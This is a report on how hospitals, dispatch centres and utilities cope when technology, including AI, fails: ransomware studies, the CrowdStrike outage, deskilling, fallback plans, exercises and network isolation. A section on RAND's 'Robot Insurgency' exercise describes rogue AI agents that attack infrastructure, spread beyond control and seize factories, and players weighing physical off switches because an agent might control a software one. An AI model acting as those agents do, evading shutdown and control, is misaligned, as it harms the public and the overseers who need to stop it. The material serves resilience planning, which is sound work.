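*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked claims from Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the paper's abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

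Measuring the effect on deaths is harder because patients with minor problems go home sooner, so those in hospital on any given day are sicker than average. The researchers therefore used similar hospitals that were not attacked as a baseline. At those hospitals, patients who were there on the day of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than patients whose stays fell entirely within the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, this gap was about 1.2 points wider, which is the estimated effect of the attack.

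After adjusting for age, illness and type of admission, Neprash and colleagues estimated that an attack raised the death rate among patients already in hospital by 1.27 percentage points. The estimate was 1.40 points when they used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison. About 3.7 per cent of all patients in the sample died in hospital, so the relative increase is 34 to 38 per cent, or one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients who were in hospital when the attack began.

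The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure is wide, at roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduces the figure only slightly, to 1.15 points, but weakens the statistical evidence. The study's main strength is that the timing of the attacks was close to random. Death rates and patient numbers in the preceding week did not predict when an attack would come.

In the working version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home. The published paper replaced that version's figures for in-hospital deaths, and the finding is best treated as a reason to be cautious about how many years of life the attacks took.

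The same version reported that the number of clinicians at work did not change during an attack. Since the hospitals were treating fewer patients, each clinician had fewer to look after than usual, but patients still died at a higher rate. Revenue from scans and other imaging fell by 44 per cent in the first week, which gives a rough idea of how much information clinicians were missing. As in Victoria, having enough staff did not make up for the lost information.

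The length of an outage probably matters a great deal. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, but it was over in less than a day, and a later analysis found no difference in deaths. Successful cyberattacks push hospitals into manual procedures for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. In an outage of that length, an ambulance service with ten days' worth of cards would have to reorder twice.

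A hospital would usually lose much less from a crashed AI tool than from ransomware. If software that drafts clinical notes stops, doctors can still open the scans. These death rates are therefore a guide to what happens when a hospital loses nearly all its systems for weeks. An AI failure would cause that only if many of those systems depended on the same model. The rates don't measure the harm from a tool that keeps running but gives wrong doses.

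### Crowding at the hospitals next door

Patients who cannot go to the affected hospital go to others, many by ambulance. In May 2021 ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego County that together handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) compared 19,857 visits over 12 weeks at two nearby emergency departments whose own computers worked normally.

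| Measure | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals, total | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Typical (median) wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Typical stay in the department for patients the hospital admitted | 614 minutes | 822 minutes | 680 minutes |
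| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Typical time from arrival to brain scan, suspected strokes | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

The longer stays are probably the worst of these effects for responders, because a patient who waits more than three extra hours for a bed occupies a space that the next ambulance needs. During the attack, hospitals across the county turned ambulances away for a combined 47 hours a day, up from 27 before it.

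The stroke figures are more encouraging. Twice as many stroke patients arrived, but they got their scans as quickly as before. The departments evidently protected their most urgent work while other patients waited longer, much as they would in a planned reduction in service. In a far larger sample, Neprash and colleagues also found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Hospitals seem able to cope with a neighbour's outage if their own systems work.

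The San Diego study covers one attack and has no comparison group, so ordinary seasonal change could explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it, because ambulance arrivals rose by 35 per cent and then fell back. The study argues that planners should treat such attacks as regional disasters. Neighbouring hospitals, like dispatch centres that take each other's calls, can help only if they do not rely on the product that failed.

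### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A failure not caused by AI has already hit neighbouring hospitals at the same time. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one in person.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a system that was already running to detect ransomware attacks. The system regularly checked from outside whether hospitals' online services responded. Services stopped responding just after the CrowdStrike update at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with usable data, or about a third. The researchers examined 1,098 of the affected services by hand and judged that 239 were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and the records that ambulance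 crews send ahead.

Most services came back within six hours, but about 8 per cent were out for more than two days. The researchers inferred the outages from silence on the network and did not confirm them with the hospitals, so some wards may have carried on with a local copy. They did not measure harm to patients, and the sample included only organisations that use one large supplier's records software.

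Dispatch centres lost software in the same failure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*, people in Phoenix could still call 911, but call takers recorded callers' details by hand, and Portland's dispatch system was among the city computers affected.

This is probably the closest precedent for a bad update to a widely used AI model, because one supplier's mistake reached hospitals and ambulance dispatchers on the same morning. An online AI service might be easier to repair, since the supplier can restore the old version centrally, but AI inside equipment on the premises might need the same visits to each machine.

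### Which skills fade

Staff who have worked with automation for years may no longer be good at doing the automated task by hand. The best evidence on this comes from other professions.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, in routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, and this was mostly true even of those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position. Others struggled to work out the next navigational step or to recognise that an instrument had failed.

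During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI tools can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined procedures done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a tool. Doctors found at least one of these growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

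The doctors were experienced, so a drop of six points within months is striking. But the study was observational, and patients or workloads may have differed between the two periods. The drop could also reflect reduced attention more than lost skill, if doctors who were used to a prompt looked less carefully without one. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse, but just as harmful when the tool fails.

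These studies suggest that dispatch staff will remember how to fill in a card and use a radio. They are more likely to lose their skill at judging things they have left to software, such as which crew can get there first or whether a caller's story fits the address on the screen. They need the same skill to suspect a silent failure, so a centre that loses it may not start its fallback. The size of the effect in colonoscopy can't be assumed to apply to dispatch, because colonoscopy is a visual search task.

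Staff who never learned a manual skill need more than the short refresher that might be enough for someone who is merely rusty. The pilots in the simulator had all once learned to navigate without a map display, but a call taker who joins after AI transcription arrives may never have taken down an address by ear from a screaming caller. The Spanish ambulance staff who could not work their older radios during the Iberian blackout may also never have learned how. South East Coast deals with this problem by teaching paper working in new recruits' initial training.

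Taking over from an AI system is also harder than working by hand from the start, because it tends to happen at a bad moment. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, an analysis of AI-controlled machines in infrastructure, that stress narrows people's attention and makes them misjudge more often. An AI system is most likely to hand over a situation that is outside its training data, and such situations are also likely to confuse people.

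### When a fallback counts

Writing about British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that regulators have concentrated on whether an AI system is trustworthy and have paid less attention to whether a service can continue without it. Firms routinely name human oversight as their protection. In Shelby's view, a documented fallback "is not a control" unless enough people are there to do the work, they can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability.

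To apply the test, a firm lists each AI system that an important service relies on and asks how it could replace that system. It may be able to switch to another model, or run a reduced service with people or simpler software. If it has no alternative, the service fails when the AI does. Shelby warns that a system can slide towards having no alternative without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a company installs an AI assistant for customers and keeps its call centre as the fallback, then cuts the call centre's staff because the assistant is doing so well, while its risk register still lists the call centre as the fallback.

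Shelby illustrates this argument with worked examples from finance but offers no measurements. Evidence from hospitals and dispatch centres supports parts of it. Washington's shortage of call takers fits the requirement for staff. The colonoscopy results and the pilots' trouble with navigation fit the requirement for competence, but some skills last much better than others, so asking whether staff are "competent" in general is too crude.

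But the test is incomplete, because a fallback also needs enough capacity for a busy day and access to the facts the work depends on. Victoria's agency practised its card system and had staff who knew it, but the auditors still found the system unsatisfactory. American hospitals hit by cyberattacks kept their clinicians and had fewer patients, yet a larger share of those patients died. Both had the staff, and probably most of the skills, but lacked the information. A dispatch centre would need at least a list of open calls, a map and a rough idea of where its vehicles are.

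### Work that people cannot take over

Some automated functions have no manual version. Balancing load on a modern electricity grid can require decisions within milliseconds, and Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there because people are too slow. They match the degree of human control to the task. People supervise automated routine maintenance and can interrupt it. Actions where a mistake would be serious, such as reconnecting customers after a failure, need human approval first. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits.

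If this is right, it is wrong to require a trained human fallback for every AI system, because only another machine can protect a function that runs in milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. How to engineer those functions, and how far crews can run a grid by hand, are part of the question of how to disconnect a failed system.

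The volume of work can overwhelm staff, as can its speed. Suppose the centre that had come to rely on AI for 40 of its 100 hourly calls loses its dispatch software along with the AI. If calls take 50% longer on paper, the staff face the equivalent of 150 ordinary calls an hour instead of their usual 60. Even if they are all competent, there are too few of them, and training won't help.

Shelby would probably reply that such a centre has no fallback and should say so. That seems correct, but it is less useful to a manager with vacancies that nobody applies for. AI may be the only way to answer those 40 calls, in which case the fair comparison is with a centre that always keeps people waiting. The manager can still decide in advance which calls to drop. Sending routine callers to a recorded message would cut the workload to 90, which is 50% above normal and might be bearable for a few hours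 with people called in from home.

### Making a fallback credible

Drills are the obvious remedy, but their usefulness depends on how they are run. South East Coast gave its existing staff an eight-hour day of training in working on paper and plans annual refreshers. Its procedure also covers planned outages, such as those for software updates. A planned outage is a drill with real callers at a time the service has chosen. The service can use it to measure how many minutes each step takes, a figure missing from Victoria's audit.

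A paper system looks better on a quiet night than it would on a busy one. A centre that has measured five minutes per incident at 3 am can calculate the workload for a Saturday evening, then rehearse it with invented calls. Exercises for senior staff do not test this workload. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a computer-failure exercise for the crisis team at a German university hospital, the first at a large hospital in the country as far as its organisers knew. The exercise could reveal gaps in the plans, but it did not show how many patients a ward can manage on paper.

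Drills for AI failures should also let dispatchers practise judgement, since that seems to fade first. A supervisor could hide the software's ambulance recommendations for an hour, ask dispatchers to choose, and then compare the choices. Colleagues could include a few wrong addresses in a training session without warning and see who queries them.

Keeping staff who can work without AI is the expensive part. A centre could set a minimum number of them for each shift, based on the calls it has decided it must answer. It would have to keep to that minimum even when the budget is tight and the AI is working well, which is when the extra staff look wasteful. Sharing calls with another centre helps if that centre doesn't rely on the same systems. South East Coast's two ambulance control rooms pass calls to each other by phone, and other ambulance services can send them calls by radio.

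Simpler software can fill some of the gap between full automation and cards. After its failures, Victoria's agency developed CAD Lite, a cut-down version of its dispatch system that kept some map information. South East Coast's laptops and stand-alone triage software do a similar job. Shelby gives the example of a bank that could keep its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments after replacing them with a machine-learning model. A dispatch centre could likewise keep an ordinary program that suggests the nearest free ambulance by distance. It would be worse than an AI model that allows for traffic, but much better than a dispatcher's guess.

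The simple version must not share the component that failed. A reduced copy of the main system may well contain the same fault or rely on the same network. The simple version also needs current maps and someone who remembers how to start it, and these small expenses are easy to cut.

Finally, someone has to know when to switch to working by hand. Shelby proposes that organisations decide beforehand how many wrong answers count as a failure, and check for them using test cases with known answers. A dispatch centre could play 20 recorded calls to its transcription software every shift. If the software got one address in ten wrong, the test would catch at least one error in 88 per cent of shifts. If it got one in a hundred wrong, the test would catch an error in 18 per cent of shifts, and with three shifts a day it would typically take about two days to find the fault.

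## Interviews with responders and emergency exercises

Auditors and medical researchers can only measure failures that have already happened. To learn how an agency would cope with a failure it has never had, researchers interview its officials and planners stage exercises. Both methods can also cover unprecedented events, including the loss of human control over an AI system.

### Eight senior officials

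Connor and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, interviewed eight senior officials, each from a different American agency. Three worked for fire departments, three for ambulance services and two for emergency management departments, in areas of about 200,000 to 10 million people. The researchers asked about the technology and past failures of each official's agency, then presented a fictional terrorist attack and asked how the agency would respond.

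In the scenario, the attack begins with false calls about gunmen at two synagogues, which send police and ambulances to the wrong places. Minutes later, a flood of calls hits the 911 centre. The callers hang up or stay silent, so people with real emergencies have to queue or redial, and calls overflow to the backup centres. The attackers then strike three targets at once. A radio jammer hidden in an apartment between the targets makes it hard for the arriving crews to coordinate. Four of the officials remarked on how realistic this was.

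The researchers had rated known types of attack by likelihood and severity, and they put the most severe one from each of the low, medium and high likelihood groups into the scenario, with one exception. Forged radio messages were in the low-likelihood group and had the highest severity rating of all, but the researchers knew of no case outside controlled conditions, so they used jamming instead. Of the attacks on their list, forgery most resembles a silent AI failure, since crews would follow false instructions that sounded normal. Because the scenario left out forgery, the officials had to cope with missing information but not with much false information, apart from the hoax calls at the start.

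All eight agencies had some plan for carrying on without their usual technology. Seven officials said their agencies were used to working when data terminals were down or dispatchers could not assign crews by computer. Six said dispatchers could switch to pen and paper. Three agencies had a liaison officer at the local dispatch centre, permanently or when needed. Four officials cited PACE plans, and four cited continuity of operations plans, which set out how an organisation keeps its essential work going in a crisis.

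Several officials had been through 911 outages and expected to handle a flood of false calls the same way, because the public cannot get through in either case. One added that a deliberate flood would at least make the agency suspect "something might be brewing". Using the same response whatever the cause works when an AI system has crashed but not when it is still running.

The officials were less sure about long or complicated failures. Four agencies had discussed a worst-case scenario, but only two had turned the discussion into formal procedures. One official said colleagues had told him or her they would get through it somehow, and asked them, "where is that part written down?" Another said it was hard to take on a giant planning project while the city was already handling 35,000 calls a year.

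The agencies had done less training than planning. Two officials said their leaders and front-line staff did not regularly practise their continuity plans. Only one agency had trained for a technology failure in the middle of an emergency, with an exercise that combined a cyber incident and a brush fire. Fallback skills fade without practice, so fewer than six agencies may actually be able to work with pen and paper.

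Between them, the eight agencies also used 15 cloud programs, run by others, for staffing, stock, incident reports and other office work. A ransomware attack on one supplier of staffing software had disrupted four of the agencies, which went back to pen and paper. One managed partly because it still had old records that it had planned to destroy within a couple of months. This common-cause failure is the closest thing in the interviews to a fault in a shared AI product. The damage was limited because an agency can answer calls for a few hours without knowing next week's rota, but the agencies had to wait for someone else to fix the software.

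Six of the officials described agreements under which neighbouring agencies send crews to help. These agreements are valuable in a large fire but less so when dispatch fails, because the extra crews also need dispatchers to tell them where to go.

Six agencies also relied on others, usually the city's technology department, for technical expertise. One official liked this because updates happened in the background. Another, whose department had lost its own technology staff to the city, said there were too few of them and they no longer worked only for the department. With this arrangement, if an AI address tool starts making odd mistakes overnight, the ambulance service may have nobody on duty who can tell whether the tool is at fault.

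### Written procedures or improvisation

The officials disagreed about how to prepare front-line staff. Some wanted standard procedures that everyone would follow, and one hoped to write a book that staff could "pull off the wall" when 911 or the radios failed. Others preferred to trust their crews. Their agencies also had written procedures but used them mostly as informal guidelines, and one official said that none of these procedures fitted an attack like the one in the scenario. Four officials wanted a mix of the two approaches.

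Past emergencies provide a reasonable case for improvising. When one official's agency lost nearly all its communications in a major natural disaster, its crews "just went out, found people, and rescued them", the official said. Spanish ambulance crews also improvised during the Iberian blackout.

Crews can only improvise with methods they know. Three officials said that newer staff were unfamiliar with the methods their agencies had used before computers, and that the people who remembered them were leaving. One of the three had seen ransomware lock the dispatch software, and doubted that any dispatcher still working there had ever used the old card system. Another recalled veteran fire chiefs fetching a dusty book and showing newcomers how things used to be done. That agency needed both the book and people who remembered that it existed.

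How much responders should improvise probably depends on the job. A crew in a flooded street can see who needs rescuing, but in a dispatch centre many people have to fill in the same card and pass it along in the same order, so a dispatcher who invents their own method confuses the rest. South East Coast's colour-coded cards and orange tabards would be hard to improvise when the screens go blank.

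Similarly, noticing a silent AI failure takes judgement, because no procedure can list every odd address. But a written rule makes it easier to switch the system off, since a tired supervisor may otherwise hesitate.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Six of the eight agencies interviewed could switch to paper, but with so few interviews, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 35 and 97 per cent even if the agencies had been picked at random. The researchers instead chose cities that were large or seemed likely terrorist targets, and everyone who took part came from the West or the South. A volunteer fire department in a rural county may have less technology to lose, but also fewer people to fall back on.

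The police officers who replied were reluctant to share operational details, so none took part. The researchers left out public works departments because they are not usually involved in the first response to terrorism, and did not recruit dispatch centres as a separate group. The claim that dispatchers could switch to paper may therefore come partly from officials who do not run the dispatch floor. No one asked about AI, and the interviews contain no direct evidence on how an agency would handle a system that gives wrong answers or resists being stopped.

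Officials also describe their plans from memory and have reasons to present their agencies well. Seven of the eight expressed confidence in coping with disruption, while five raised over-reliance on technology as a problem. Their admissions of over-reliance deserve more weight than their confidence, because few officials would invent a gap in their own agency's plans. Even a well-practised fallback can perform poorly, as one did in Victoria.

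Connor and colleagues conclude that the agencies they studied were prepared for short failures but likely to struggle with long ones, or with a failure that coincides with an attack. They decline to say whether American emergency services as a whole are prepared, because the country has more than 78,000 agencies.

Responders beyond these eight also worry about over-reliance. *Voices of first responders* (Dawkins, Buchanan and Prettyman, 2021) reported on much larger research for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which included interviews with nearly 200 responders and a national survey with about 7,000 responses. It covered police and dispatchers as well as fire and ambulance crews. According to Connor and colleagues, participants in both the interviews and the survey repeatedly complained that responders had become "too dependent" on technology. One respondent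 warned that over-reliance makes responders freeze when the technology fails.

NIST's researchers studied communication technology in general and published before chatbots and AI call takers became common. Their survey is good evidence that many responders worry about losing their tools, but it cannot show how many would freeze without them, because the respondents gave opinions, sometimes about their colleagues.

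### How a PACE plan works

A PACE plan is meant to prevent that kind of freezing by making sure staff already know what to try next. The people at both ends of a conversation have to follow the same plan. If a dispatcher switches to radio while the crew waits by a mobile phone, they can't reach each other even though both channels work.

Here is an invented plan for an ambulance service:

| Level | How the dispatcher reaches a crew | What it relies on |
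|---|---|---|
| Primary | Job details on the data terminal | Dispatch software and carrier A's mobile network |
| Alternate | Voice radio | The service's own masts, linked by carrier A's cables |
| Contingency | The crew's mobile phone | Carrier A's mobile network |
| Emergency | Satellite phone | A satellite company and a charged handset |

The plan needs a rule for when to move from one level to the next. For example, if a crew has not confirmed a job within two minutes, the dispatcher calls them by radio, and if two radio calls go unanswered, the dispatcher calls their mobile. Crews need a rule too, such as checking in by radio if their terminal has been silent for half an hour, because a silent terminal can mean either that there are no jobs or that the network is down.

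Planners can easily neglect the last column. If each of the four methods has a one in ten chance of failing in a bad storm, and they fail independently, all four fail together about once in 10,000 storms. But if a fault at carrier A disables the first three at once, the service effectively has two methods, and it loses both about once in 100 storms. A faulty AI system managing carrier A's network would disable the same three methods, and could do so on a calm day.

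The service could improve this plan cheaply. It could buy the crews' phones from a different carrier. Many radios can also connect directly to each other over short distances, without masts. As a last resort, which would be slow but depend on very little, crews who have heard nothing for an hour could drive to a hospital agreed beforehand, where a runner would bring them jobs on paper.

Neighbouring agencies need compatible plans too. If one service's alternate is radio and the other's is mobile phones, their crews may lose touch at the scene of a large accident even though each plan works within its own service. One official told Connor and colleagues that agencies in the area discussed a shared PACE plan at quarterly meetings.

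Under a PACE plan, staff switch to the next channel when the current one goes quiet. If an AI system fails silently, for example by sending a wrong address, the channel stays busy and staff have no cue to switch. For the most urgent calls, the call taker could pass on the address by voice, repeating what the caller said instead of reading it from the screen. This takes staff time on every such call, so a centre might do it only for cardiac arrests, or only in the weeks after a software update.

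### Louisville and the power grid

Exercises are one way to find out whether written plans work in practice. In a 2023 exercise called Operation Red Dawn, staff at MetroSafe, Louisville's emergency call centre, received reports that a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material, had gone off at an entertainment venue. They then learned that hackers had breached their own systems. Officials facing degraded technology said they were unsure whether they could keep operating, according to Connor and colleagues.

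Louisville's planners had combined an emergency with the loss of the tools for handling it. Officials sounded less sure in this exercise than most of the officials in the later interviews. An official can say in an interview that dispatchers would switch to paper without being asked where the paper is, as they would be in an exercise. Connor and colleagues mention the exercise only briefly, and it is unclear whether the organisers switched any systems off or staff only discussed what they would do.

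The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, runs a far bigger exercise for the electricity industry every two years, called GridEx. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SecurityWeek (2025) attributes part of the rise to new ways of taking part.

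The organisers of GridEx VIII imagined a foreign state attacking the grid. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats in the scenario. Players received a sequence of simulated events at their own workplaces while a control team near Washington managed the exercise. According to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025*, a registration page for the exercise, players responded by following their own procedures and simulating the messages they would have exchanged. Executives held a separate discussion the next day.

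Two of the exercise's aims were to find weak points in PACE communications when communications systems fail and to practise coordination with telecommunications, gas and water companies. Both are relevant to the concern that power crews and phone companies could each be left waiting for the other. NERC published its lessons in March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). According to the summary in Threat Beat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, NERC recommended better communication by the reliability coordinators, who watch over the grid across whole regions, and the council through which electricity executives deal with the government, so that they could keep coordinating in a large emergency.

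The exercise also exposed confusion over roles. In one part, several drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Utility Dive reported that players pointed out that government agencies had issued differing guidance on which laws apply and which equipment utilities may use. Utilities generally deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which is often too late. An exercise can find this sort of problem through discussion alone, because the gap lies in the rules.

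The same question could arise if an AI system failed and the utility that uses it, the company that sold it and the regulator each expected another to order the shutdown. The recommendations NERC publicised did not cover AI. A scenario in which a utility's own AI software misleads its control room would fit the existing format of GridEx, and GridEx IX is due in 2027.

Players in GridEx VIII probably did not lose their communications, since they had to be reachable to receive the simulated events and they simulated the exchange of information. Individual utilities may have gone further and tried out radios or satellite phones. For the others, the exercise tested whether the plan included backup communications and whether people knew about them, which is useful but much easier than using them to reach a crew.

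### Rogue AI agents at the negotiating table

The Robot Insurgency exercise made AI the source of the emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that the research organisation RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who took the roles of the senior officials on the US National Security Council. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

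In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown.

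The players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they asked for ways to trace such an attack quickly.

The officials in the Georgia Tech interviews held nearly the opposite view, that the cause made little practical difference. The two groups were thinking about different jobs. A dispatcher with a dead phone line has the same next task whoever cut it, while a president's next task depends on who did.

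The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They named stronger cyber defences for infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres the attackers might control, and plans for stopping dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They struggled to say how anyone would do this. They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, and they did not know which systems were most at risk. Some thought off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since an AI agent might control a software switch.

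Players in all four groups asked for more selective ways to shut systems down and a better idea of how shutdowns would affect everyone else. This matters to responders because an order to disconnect a city's vulnerable systems could stop an attack on the water pumps but also cut off the dispatch software or the phone network it relies on. Smith and colleagues list current officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, but none from the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA and the federal disaster agency. They also don't mention any firefighters, dispatchers or utility engineers among the players.

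The players kept their own means of communication during the exercise. They sat together with a facilitator and could ask an expert questions. Every group recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that the government would need another trusted way to talk to people. The other three did not raise this, although the scenario gave them good reason to.

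People doing an emergency exercise in a room with working lights tend to assume that their messages will get through. Designers could correct this by telling players that in the second half they may send only three messages, and that one of them will not arrive.

Some of the other conclusions follow from how RAND designed the exercise. Many players thought a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop, but in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world before players could act. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen. Their exercise is good for finding decisions that nobody has prepared for, but not for estimating how likely the crisis is. It also skips the week between the two halves, when responders would have done most of their work.

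The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the US government's first AI exercise in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and another that September. It drew on both exercises in writing a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. Sharing information is important when an AI product fails in many places at once, but running an ambulance service while the product is down is a different task.

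### Taking the phones away

None of these exercises clearly made players do their jobs without their own communications.

| Exercise | Players | Was AI the source? | Did players lose their own communications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Red Dawn, 2023 | Louisville's emergency call centre and officials | No | In the scenario, their technology was degraded. Whether anyone switched it off is unclear |
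| GridEx VIII, 2025 | More than 370 organisations | No, a foreign state attacked | Probably not, though they reviewed their backups |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 people playing senior national security officials | Yes | No. One of four groups realised that they would |

Organisers have good reasons to leave the phones on during an exercise. A dispatch centre must keep answering real 911 calls, and a discussion around a table is much cheaper. But the exercise then leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is responding without phones.

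A dispatch centre could come closer to the conditions of a real outage without risking real calls. Off-shift staff could work in a training room with spare equipment while colleagues ring in with invented emergencies. Partway through, the organisers would cut the data terminals and collect everyone's mobile phones. They would keep one working line so they could stop the exercise if something real happened. The centre could then count how many crews the dispatchers had reached after ten minutes, and by which method.

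The power company and the phone company should take part in the same exercise, since each may be waiting for the other to restore service. The organisers could simulate a dead power line and a phone mast with two hours of battery left, then see how a repair crew gets confirmation that the line is safe to touch. The exercise would also show whether both companies plan to borrow the same satellite phone.

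Testing for a silent failure is harder because people are on guard during an exercise. Players who know the exercise is about AI will distrust the AI from the start and seem much more alert than usual. A utility could instead announce a storm exercise and quietly give its control room an outage map that shows the fault in the wrong place. The organisers would measure how long it takes somebody to question the map, and whether that person knows whom to tell. They would have to use simulated equipment throughout. They would also have to explain the deception afterwards, because staff who feel tricked by managers may be slower to report their own mistakes next time.

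## Disconnecting a failed system and running at reduced service

In an AI failure, engineers may have to disconnect one of their own tools while keeping electricity and phone service running. Little guidance covers this case directly, but security agencies have written a good deal about cutting off hackers, and much of the work is the same.

### Six steps to isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice on isolating vital systems, published in July 2026 with partner agencies abroad, gives detailed instructions. The directorate is Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The agencies were thinking of state-backed hackers who enter a utility's network and wait for a crisis, and they do not discuss AI failures. Applied to a company that runs a region's high-voltage power lines, their six steps look like this:

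1. The company lists its vital systems, meaning the fewest it needs to deliver electricity. Substation controls are on the list and billing is not.
2. It names its critical customers, such as lifeline services and military sites, and sets a target for how much power they will get.
3. It groups computers and networks by how critical they are and how exposed to threats.
4. It maps every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities. For each one it records the owner, what the link carries and how long the company can do without it.
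5. It builds points at which staff can cut these connections.
6. It writes a plan for cutting them in stages, and tests it.

The fifth step involves both physical separation and isolation, which the agencies define differently. A network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the network and keep working. A company could have separation without isolation if, for example, its control network has its own switches but stops working without an hourly forecast from an office computer. If one switch carries both office email and commands to substations, the networks are not separate, and an engineer who unplugs it loses both.

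Substations may be hundreds of kilometres apart. A power company with its own fibre-optic cable can reserve some strands for vital systems, but one that rents lines from a phone company has to share equipment. In that case, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend treating the phone company's network as hostile and encrypting the traffic with a dedicated device. Encryption can stop a faulty system in that network from altering a command unnoticed, but it cannot keep the line open. If the phone company's AI takes the network down, the power company needs another way to reach its substations.

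### Hidden shared services

Even a network with its own cables may rely on small services that run elsewhere, and the agencies list several. Staff may log in through an identity server on the office network. Computers may find each other through the office's address-lookup service, the kind of service that failed at Amazon in 2025. Clocks may get the time from the internet, and without it the logs from two substations may conflict about which breaker opened first. Backups, engineering documents and the certificates that prove a machine's identity may also be out of reach once the network is disconnected.

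The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss such dependencies. Suppose a company has two control rooms, and each can check passwords through the other. Engineers test the first room by cutting its office link, but staff can still log in through the second. The second room passes its test the same way. In a real emergency the company cuts both links, and nobody can log in.

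A one-hour test could succeed at a company that would be in difficulty after a week, because clocks drift slowly and a certificate causes no trouble until it expires. The agencies also advise keeping a paper copy of the isolation plan, since the plan may be stored on one of the servers being disconnected.

### Cutting off an AI system in the cloud

Suppose the power company uses an AI model that runs in a supplier's cloud. The model forecasts electricity demand and advises on switching, which means opening and closing breakers to take a line out for maintenance or to route power around a fault. Staff decide whether to follow the advice. The model receives grid measurements and returns its advice through the company's office network.

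The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of a five-stage plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The table's second column comes from their example, and the other two columns apply it to the AI.

| Stage | What the company cuts | Effect on the AI | What staff then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control network | It still works, but the supplier's engineers cannot log in to the control-room software that shows its advice | Engineers who work from home travel to the site |
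| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on the company's premises | It still works | Engineers leave their desks and work in the control room or at substations |
| 3 | All links between the control network and other company networks | It gets no new measurements, and its advice no longer reaches the control room | They forecast demand themselves and plan switching from written procedures |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other utilities' control networks | No further effect | They exchange readings with neighbouring utilities by phone or radio |
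| 5 | Every remaining link | No further effect | They agree power flows by voice and rely on what their own control room can see |

The agencies say the company should define the trigger for each stage in advance, and that every plan must end in total isolation.

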